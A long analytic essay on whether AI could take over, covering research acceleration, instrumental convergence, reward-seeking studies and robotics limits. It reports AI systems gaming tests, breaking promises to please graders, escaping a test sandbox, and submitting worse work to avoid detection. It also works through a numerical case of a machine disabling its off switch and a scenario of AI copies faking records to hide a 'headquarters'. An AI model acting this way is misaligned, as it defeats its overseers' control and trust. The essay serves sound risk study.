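Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy uses the term "dramatically accelerated progress" when capability grows twice as fast as it ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic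 said it might soon meet that threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works backwards from that doubling in three steps.

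Of the two sources of effective compute, training compute and algorithms, AI research speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because

1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2.

Better algorithms require both labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that σ is 1, so output grows with the square root of labor. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labor needed to perhaps ten times as much. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would have to coordinate.

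Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, which is close to this result. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

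The same calculation can run forwards. If the value of researchers' work only doubled, algorithms would improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast, and overall progress would be

1/3 + 2/3 × 1.4 ≈ 1.3

times as fast as before. That is the bottom of the range METR considered unsurprising. A true twofold acceleration therefore requires either that Anthropic's researchers gain far more from AI than the survey's participants did, or that computing limits research less than Cotra assumes.

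Cotra writes that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the pace will keep doubling endlessly after the first doubling. In the model above, the pace doubles whether λ is 0.5 or 1.2, but it keeps doubling only when λ is 1.2.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

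About a month later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that improves itself without their help.

Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be accurate. If ideas are getting harder to find and AI does enough of the extra work to make up for it, progress continues at a steady rate instead of slowing. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding up progress. Things may also have changed quickly in the autumn, or he may have been speaking more loosely in an interview than Google does in a safety report.

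The difference between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain away, but several things could narrow it. The companies may measure capability differently. Todd discusses a similar discrepancy between Anthropic's index and Epoch's in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while Epoch's is influenced more by difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming agents are more useful for AI research. If models have recently improved fastest at programming, an index with more programming will show more acceleration.

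The companies may also get their progress from different places. Kaplan's statement in December that better algorithms produced most of the recent growth in capability fits METR's finding that training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Suppose AI makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast at both companies. If algorithms supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth at Anthropic, its overall pace doubles. If they supplied only a third at Google, with computing supplying the rest, Google's pace rises by half:

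2/3 + 1/3 × 2.5 = 1.5.

An increase of that size would be easier to miss in noisy data, especially if Google's researchers were also getting somewhat less help from AI. Neither company has published the shares needed to test this explanation. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or its pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

A fair comparison would apply the same index to both companies' internal models over the same months and count the computing power each uses for experiments. If AI progress at Anthropic is still about twice its old rate in late 2027, while spending on chips and staff has kept growing as before, the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an explosion. If progress has instead reached four or five times the old rate and computing power hasn't grown any faster than before, the evidence will be much closer to the extraordinary standard Thorstad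 demands.

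## Would machines come to have goals that conflict with ours?

The takeover argument requires machines whose goals conflict with ours, and machines could get such goals in two ways. They might take on human drives, such as the urge to dominate. Or training might give them goals that suit the training tasks but depart from what their developers intended in new situations. Critics tend to attack the first idea, while Christiano and most others who expect a takeover rely on the second.

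### Human drives in machines

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against the first idea in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance because evolution gave our species both. Our ancestors lived in groups in which high rank brought food and mates. A machine has no such history, so it would have a drive to dominate only if someone built one in. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are very intelligent but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

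The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. Bostrom agrees but finds this alarming, because it means that a very intelligent machine needn't care about people.

These objections work well against stories about robots that come to resent their masters. They are weaker for language models, which learn by imitating human writing and could pick up human motives from it. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "Mecha-Hitler" on X. A model can evidently take on an ugly role that nobody intended. But human writing also contains plenty of loyalty, caution and respect for the law, so imitation alone is a weak reason to expect machines to want power.

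### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

The usual reply to LeCun and Pinker is that a machine could seek power without any drive to dominate. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals would all have reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence.

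Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a report, which is worth V = 10 points to it. There is a chance p = 0.2 that its operator will shut it down first. It can disable the off switch, but the time this takes costs it c = 0.5 points. Its expected scores are

leave the switch alone: (1 − p) · V = 8

disable the switch: V − c = 9.5

The machine does better by disabling the switch whenever c is less than p · V, which is 2 here. Its goal doesn't include survival, so once it has finished the report it has no reason to stay on.

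Goals can also conflict without any hostility. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but the two people become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

In an online debate in 2019, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave LeCun a similar example, about a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without adding safeguards to its objective. In the example above, a 5-point penalty for tampering would be enough, because the machine would then lose 5.5 points by disabling the switch and gain only 2.

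LeCun's answer works if engineers can write the penalty into the machine's own goal. Developers of today's models mostly can't do that. They reward and penalize behavior during training, so a penalty applies only when they notice the tampering. If they notice it with probability d, and the machine cares only about its score, it disables the switch when

c + d · 5 < p · V.

When d is 0.4, the left side is 2.5 and the machine leaves the switch alone, but when d falls to 0.2, the left side falls to 1.5 and the machine disables the switch. The safeguard therefore depends on how good people are at catching the machine, so the machine has a reason to hide what it does.

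### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states and each state has a reward. They defined power roughly as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

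In a simple case, an agent can shut down, which leads to a single final outcome, or stay on and choose among n others. If we assign rewards to these n + 1 outcomes at random, treating them all alike, the best outcome requires staying on with probability

n / (n + 1).

If an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on and only one by shutting down, staying on is best for 75 percent of the ways of assigning rewards. With 99 outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the figure is 99 percent. The theorem covers much more complicated worlds. If a world has certain symmetries, the best course of action keeps more options open for most ways of assigning rewards.

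The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world and always acts optimally. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward assignments, and developers don't choose among those at random. Someone who wants a machine that accepts shutdown can give the off state a high reward. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of perfect optimality, but neither result shows which goals training produces. Turner argued in 2022 that a model may reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward, let alone wanting it. The theorem therefore makes instrumental convergence precise for agents that already have certain kinds of goals, but it doesn't show whether real systems are such agents.

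### Understanding a wish and sharing it

In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips converts everything within reach into them. Brooks thinks no such machine could exist. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand that it was causing those people problems.

The machine probably would understand what we want, but it might not share our wishes, just as a con artist understands his victims' wishes very well without sharing them. The objection works against the worry that a brilliant machine would misread its instructions, but not against the worry that it would read them correctly and pursue something else. Brooks could answer that people would notice such indifference in weaker machines and correct it, which is part of his case that we'll have plenty of warning.

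He also compares AI to horses. People have lived with horses for thousands of years without a mathematical proof of how they will behave, although horses are stronger than we are and have their own desires. He considers mathematical proof of an AI's good intentions a vain hope, since large teams working for years can't prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. He is probably right about proof, but the comparison with horses is less reassuring, because people control horses by being better at planning. A horse can't work out what a fence is for or pretend to be tame in order to escape.

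Brooks does accept a modest version of the problem. After he buys an airline ticket, websites show him ads for flights to the same city. He blames a badly designed measure of success in the programs that place the ads. Those programs aren't intelligent, but more capable systems can also pursue a measure that differs from what people wanted.

### Systems that don't pursue goals single-mindedly

The machine in the shutdown example takes every opportunity to advance its goal. Grace doubts that useful systems have to be like that. She describes a spectrum with a simple thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She places "weak pseudo-agents" between them, which make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a robot could keep a house tidy by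 following a huge number of if-then rules, without ever looking for an unusual way to do it.

She thinks customers may prefer such systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If single-minded maximizers tend to cause disasters, they probably also cause many smaller problems, which would put buyers off. An AI working to make Walmart profitable could plan strategy as a good executive would, without trying to manipulate everyone's brains.

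Part of this argument is out of date. In 2022 Grace could describe a possible future in which demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, but companies now sell agents that work towards a result for hours. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had loosened its usual restrictions to see what the models could do. The agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days and concluded that the agent seemed to be looking for data related to the test and possible solutions. The agent didn't try to control anything beyond what seemed useful for the test, which is consistent with the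 Walmart system. But it did find a new and strange route to its goal, which a weak pseudo-agent would not do.

Grace also questions how different a machine's goals would have to be from ours to be dangerous. People have different values and mostly live together, partly because laws and incentives keep even nasty people from doing much harm. She compares learning values to learning faces. Image models trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She expects more data to narrow the gap between the intended goal and the learned one. The exception is a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its developers want, because its real goal could be almost anything.

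### Pleasing the grader

A model can do well in training without having learned the intended goal. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how such errors arise in agents that learn one or more tasks in sequence. It compared over 100 training sequences, tested the agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove how the agents generalized. Developers therefore need to know which features stood out during training, as well as what the reward was for, to predict what an agent has learned.

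For a language model, one such feature is the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards helpful behavior. More training data of the same kind can't distinguish them either, which weakens the case for Grace's hope that the distance will shrink.

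*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, which implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

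If G is the grader, D the other party and f a feature of the code, such as a particular kind of loop, the basic measure is

rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't.

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The two parties must be in conflict because, in earlier trials with documents about only one party, models often assumed the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behavior didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

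They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capability that included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between other pairs of parties changed little. In another task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise.

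| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. The documents that linked reward to honesty changed its behavior, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would be rewarded. Sometimes it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and still chose what it thought the grader wanted. This is direct evidence against the idea that a machine will follow our wishes because it understands them.

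OpenAI didn't release these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and their invented documents may also have favored one party in a way they didn't notice. Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the trait. The average shift in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

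In December, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Nobody has yet established how much training, or what kind, is needed to produce it.

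### Why such a trait could spread in training

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal. A model whose goal is to rule the world must reason that scoring well now will help it later, while a model whose goal is a high score can skip that step.

Variety in training may also favor reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant by the end.

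A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can pass a task with a trick that works only on that kind of task, or by working out what the grader wants. It tries both in every round, and each success makes a strategy 10 percent more common. At first the trick is a thousand times as common. After 100 rounds on one kind of task, both strategies have grown equally, and the trick is still a thousand times as common. Now spread the 100 rounds over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick gets only ten rounds of practice, while working out what the grader wants pays off in all 100. Compared with any one trick, it now has a frequency of

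(1 / 1,000) × 1.1^90 ≈ 5.3.

But trying to do what the developer intended also works on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over honest help. Reward-seeking's advantage comes from the grader's mistakes. If the grader fails to reward the intended behavior in 5 percent of rounds, reward-seeking gains on honest help by a factor of 1.1^5, or about 1.6, every 100 rounds, and by a factor of about 117 after 1,000 rounds. Small, consistent grading errors could therefore have large effects, and better graders could prevent much of the problem.

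### Cheating alone and in teams

Cheating on tests is the most visible sign that a model may be optimizing more for its score than for the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one automated test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The rules prohibited writing code just to pass the faulty test.

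Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions. It told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 (44 percent) cheated. At that stage, the agents were responding to a statement about what would count as success, much as the late version of o3 did, and being in a team had little effect.

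Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) reports that in one experiment, 94 percent of AI agents broke the rules after seeing a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only legitimate work. In another, 59 of 172 agents cheated even though a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution. In networks of 256 agents, a planted violation raised the cheating rate from 11 to 30 percent over several rounds, though warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread.

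The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The setting also matters. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run removed the cheat, but none copied it either, so the true rate of copying in that setup is probably below about 1.5 percent. Mawer concludes that the rules for accepting work are a greater danger than bad examples left in the code, which fits Vaid's finding about the acceptance sentence.

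Other models have done much worse in tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Even a low rate of cheating can produce frequent incidents when companies use agents heavily. An agent that cheated in 1 percent of its runs would have about a 63 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs.

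The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems did real damage, apparently in the same way. If it was after the test's solutions, as Hugging Face concluded, it treated a security boundary as another obstacle to a good score. That doesn't show a wish for lasting power, since the answers to a test give a model no money, allies or protection from shutdown.

### From cheating to power

Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations. It gives three reasons to think a model with these motives is less dangerous than one that patiently hides a plan to take over. First, it takes little to satisfy a model that seeks a high score. Second, its goals usually cover only its current task, so one copy would report another copy's cheating if that earned a reward. Third, it has to act now, so it tends to misbehave early,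 when people can still notice.

Redwood Research nevertheless describes four ways such models could lead to loss of control, and stresses that this is speculation. The models might do safety research that only looks good, because they make an effort only on work that someone can check. An ambition that arose by chance in one copy could spread to others through shared memory. Outsiders might bribe the models, since they want so little. A sufficiently powerful model might take control because that had become the most reliable way to secure its score.

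The last possibility follows from the shutdown example. Suppose people would give a model its 10 points 99 percent of the time. Taking control would gain it at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points. If the effort and risk of the attempt were equivalent to losing 5 points, it wouldn't be worthwhile. But if growing capability halved that loss every year, it would fall below 0.1 points in just under six years, and the model would have a reason to take over even though its goal had never changed. These numbers are invented, and they assume a model that weighs every option as strictly as the machine in the example, which Grace doubts. Developers could also reduce the gain from taking control by reliably satisfying the model's preferences, as Redwood Research recommends.

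More capability can therefore both reduce and increase the risk of conflicting goals. Better models understand instructions better, and they may be better at recognizing a faulty test, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's study. But Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because companies are greatly expanding reinforcement learning and because models that know more about their situation can more easily work out what a grader will reward. Such models may also recognize when they are being tested. In examples that Højmark and colleagues chose to illustrate this, models treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user because they expected that answer to score better. A fall in visible cheating may therefore only mean that models have become better at spotting tests.

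On balance, the 2026 studies are fairly strong evidence that training can produce goals developers didn't intend, but weak evidence that those goals include gaining power. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) still lists as open questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail.

A model that accepted a lower score now to gain access or influence later would be better evidence of power-seeking, since a model that was only maximizing its score would have no reason to do that. Vaid's cheating rates show no such trade. The safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, describes a case that comes a little closer. The model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious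 if anyone checks". It gave up part of its score to avoid detection, but it may only have been protecting the rest of its score on the same task.

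## Would greater capability bring power over the world?

A machine whose goals conflict with ours would still need money, equipment and probably human help to achieve them. People disagree about whether it could get these through intelligence alone.

### Power without a body

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that machines could defeat humanity without having bodies or being smarter than skilled people. He leaves aside why they would try. He assumes only that AI can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do, and that its copies cooperate against people.

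Developing such a system would take far more computing than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run many copies. The number that could run for a year is

copies = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies of a human-level AI could run at once, based on an older estimate by Cotra of the computing power such an AI would need. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on each one.

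Recent figures suggest a smaller number. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. If one copy used 10^13 operations a second (an invented figure), 10^26 operations would be enough to run about 300,000 copies for a year. All the world's computing, which Restrepo puts at about 10^21 operations a second, would be enough to run 100 million. A large developer has more computers than one training run needs, so it could probably run more than 300,000 copies. The copies would be a formidable workforce, especially if they worked faster than people, but there would be far fewer of them than there are people.

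People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the copies would first look for a safe place to operate, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might exploit security holes in their developer's servers and fake the records so they appeared to be doing their assigned work. Or they might recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers, and have them rent servers and buy property. The headquarters would officially belong to those people, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect. If the copies acquired enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

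AI systems did some of these things in 2026. The OpenAI agent that compromised Hugging Face's systems exploited a previously unknown flaw, and the Claude agent that Christiano described in Toronto tried to get its way by deceiving a programmer. Customers also pay billions of dollars a quarter for work that models do. But the money goes to the developers, and neither agent tried to stockpile resources. Karnofsky's argument depends on machines stockpiling resources for long enough without getting caught.

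A headquarters would also need electricity, spare parts and repairs. Human allies could provide them, but then the machines would depend on those allies, who might change their minds. To do without people altogether, the machines would need something like hands to do the physical work themselves.

### What fingers feel

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots on videos of people doing manual tasks. A video records how a hand moves but not what it feels. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With anesthetized fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took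 about four times as long.

Supporters of these companies point out that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text, often better than carefully designed rules. Brooks replies that engineers had already spent decades developing good ways to record and transmit all three so that people far away could understand them. Nobody has developed anything similar for touch. He also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. They are trained to choose each action based on what their sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

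Walking is a separate problem. A robot twice as large in every dimension has 2^3 = 8 times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its metal legs can swing with enough force to seriously injure someone. He advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot.

In his January scorecard, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in practical use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he said it might improve markedly. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids. But he has sold thousands of humanoid robots with arms and no legs to factories, so he knows the difficulties well. Even if he is right, a robot hand could be much clumsier than ours and still be good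 enough for most factory work.

### Eleven tasks out of fifteen

Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, published fifteen household challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, and Brooks cited them as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a Scientific American interview with Holson, the company Physical Intelligence had completed eleven within about three months. Its robots used a key, washed a greasy pan and made a peanut butter sandwich.

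They did this without force sensors. A camera near the fingers showed how the gripper's rubber and the object bent, and the model learned to infer the forces from that. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

These results count against Brooks's view that such training has to include touch, at least for tasks a camera can capture. A camera can't help a robot find keys at the bottom of a pocket, and Holson says nobody yet knows how to solve that problem.

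The robots were also unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 percent, with less than nine hours of new training data for most tasks. A comparison model without the company's earlier training on robot data failed every task, so skills learned on other tasks evidently helped. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only by using a tool, which was against the rules.

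A success rate of 52 percent is impressive in a demonstration and nearly useless in a home. If a chore had five such steps, the robot would finish it

0.52^5 ≈ 4 percent

of the time. To get through 100 steps in nine attempts out of ten, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.9 percent of the time. Holson warns that different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each advance in generality seems to take ten times as much data. If nine hours of data are enough for one kitchen, three such advances would bring the total to 9,000 hours. One robot would need about a year of nonstop work to collect that much, but a hundred robots could do it in four days.

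In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

### Counting robots

Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work.

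Counterpoint Research, a market research company, counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for 2025. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, cites the same research and reports that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the third quarter's growth.

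Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000, and that manufacturers were trying the robots out on factory lines.

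Parts would limit a sudden expansion. A typical humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 robots a year.

Suppliers can expand, but a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots would be fewer than one for every hundred of those workers.

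However, fighting people takes fewer machines than replacing them, and drones don't need dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16 million drones in 2025. Production of one type of small military drone began in small workshops and grew to over 2 million a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Clumsy robot hands would therefore delay machines' ability to manage without people more than their ability to do serious harm.

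### The people behind driverless taxis

A machine can also depend on people in ways that are hard to see until something goes wrong. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in traffic until the company suspended the service.

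*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a March hearing by the SFCTA, a city agency. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, blamed Waymo's management of its operations, not the cars' software (Fortune, 2025).

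In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer the cars' questions but don't drive them. If each car asked one question an hour and each answer took a minute, an assistant would have 43 minutes of work an hour and could keep up. If a power cut tripled the number of questions, 129 minutes of work would arrive every hour for each assistant, and the backlog would grow by 69 minutes an hour. These rates are invented, but they show how a service that looks almost fully automatic on an ordinary day can stop working when a few dozen people can't keep up.

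People also help Waymo's cars on the street. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays someone around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open. Other self-driving companies also depend on human help, since an inquiry by Senator Markey's office examined remote assistance at seven companies.

Waymo responded to the blackout by updating the software in all its cars, which now receive more information about power cuts and can cross dark intersections more decisively. A company can apparently remove some kinds of dependence on people in a single update, though a person still has to close a door left open. A person could refuse each request for confirmation, so the change that makes the cars more useful also gives people slightly less control over them.

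### When 30 percent of the work can't go faster

If people have to do part of a job, they limit how much machines can speed up the whole. Let b be the share of the original time spent on work that can't go any faster, and suppose machines do the rest s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b) / s).

| How much faster machines do their part | b = 30% | b = 10% | b = 1% |
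|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 9.2 | 50 |
| no limit | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

If 30 percent of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than about 3.3 times as fast. Making the machines ten times as fast achieves most of that gain, and another tenfold improvement adds little. Capability could keep growing exponentially while its effect on the world leveled off, much as a shortage of computing power might hold back AI research.

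The speed-up would then depend mainly on whether b falls. Cutting b from 30 to 10 percent raises the maximum speed-up from 3.3 to 10 times. No improvement in the machines' own part of the work could raise that maximum. Companies would have a strong incentive to look for ways to reduce b, as Waymo did.

Even a threefold speed-up could be decisive if it lasted. A country that designed and built weapons 3.3 times as fast as its rivals would do in a decade what would take them 33 years. A limit of about this size on the speed-up is therefore stronger evidence against a takeover within weeks than against one that takes ten years.

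### Factories that build factories

The arithmetic above assumes that machines will remain unable to do some kinds of work. The research group Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for what might happen if AI and robots could do all of it, including making more robots. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then machines reproduce themselves without human labor, and finally they build things with atomic precision.

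The first phase doesn't require dexterous robots. A model that can see through an untrained worker's camera could tell the worker which part to fit next. Karnofsky's copies could use people the same way if they could pay or deceive them.

The physicist Damon Binder estimated that a self-reproducing economy could double in size about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. In an interview with Forethought, he explains that he used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how quickly the economy could expand if labor were free.

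Suppose, for example, that a factory can make enough machinery in a year to equip a second factory, after replacing its own worn-out parts. Today the second factory would stand empty until someone found workers for it. If each factory also made the robots to staff the one it equips, the number of working factories would double every year.

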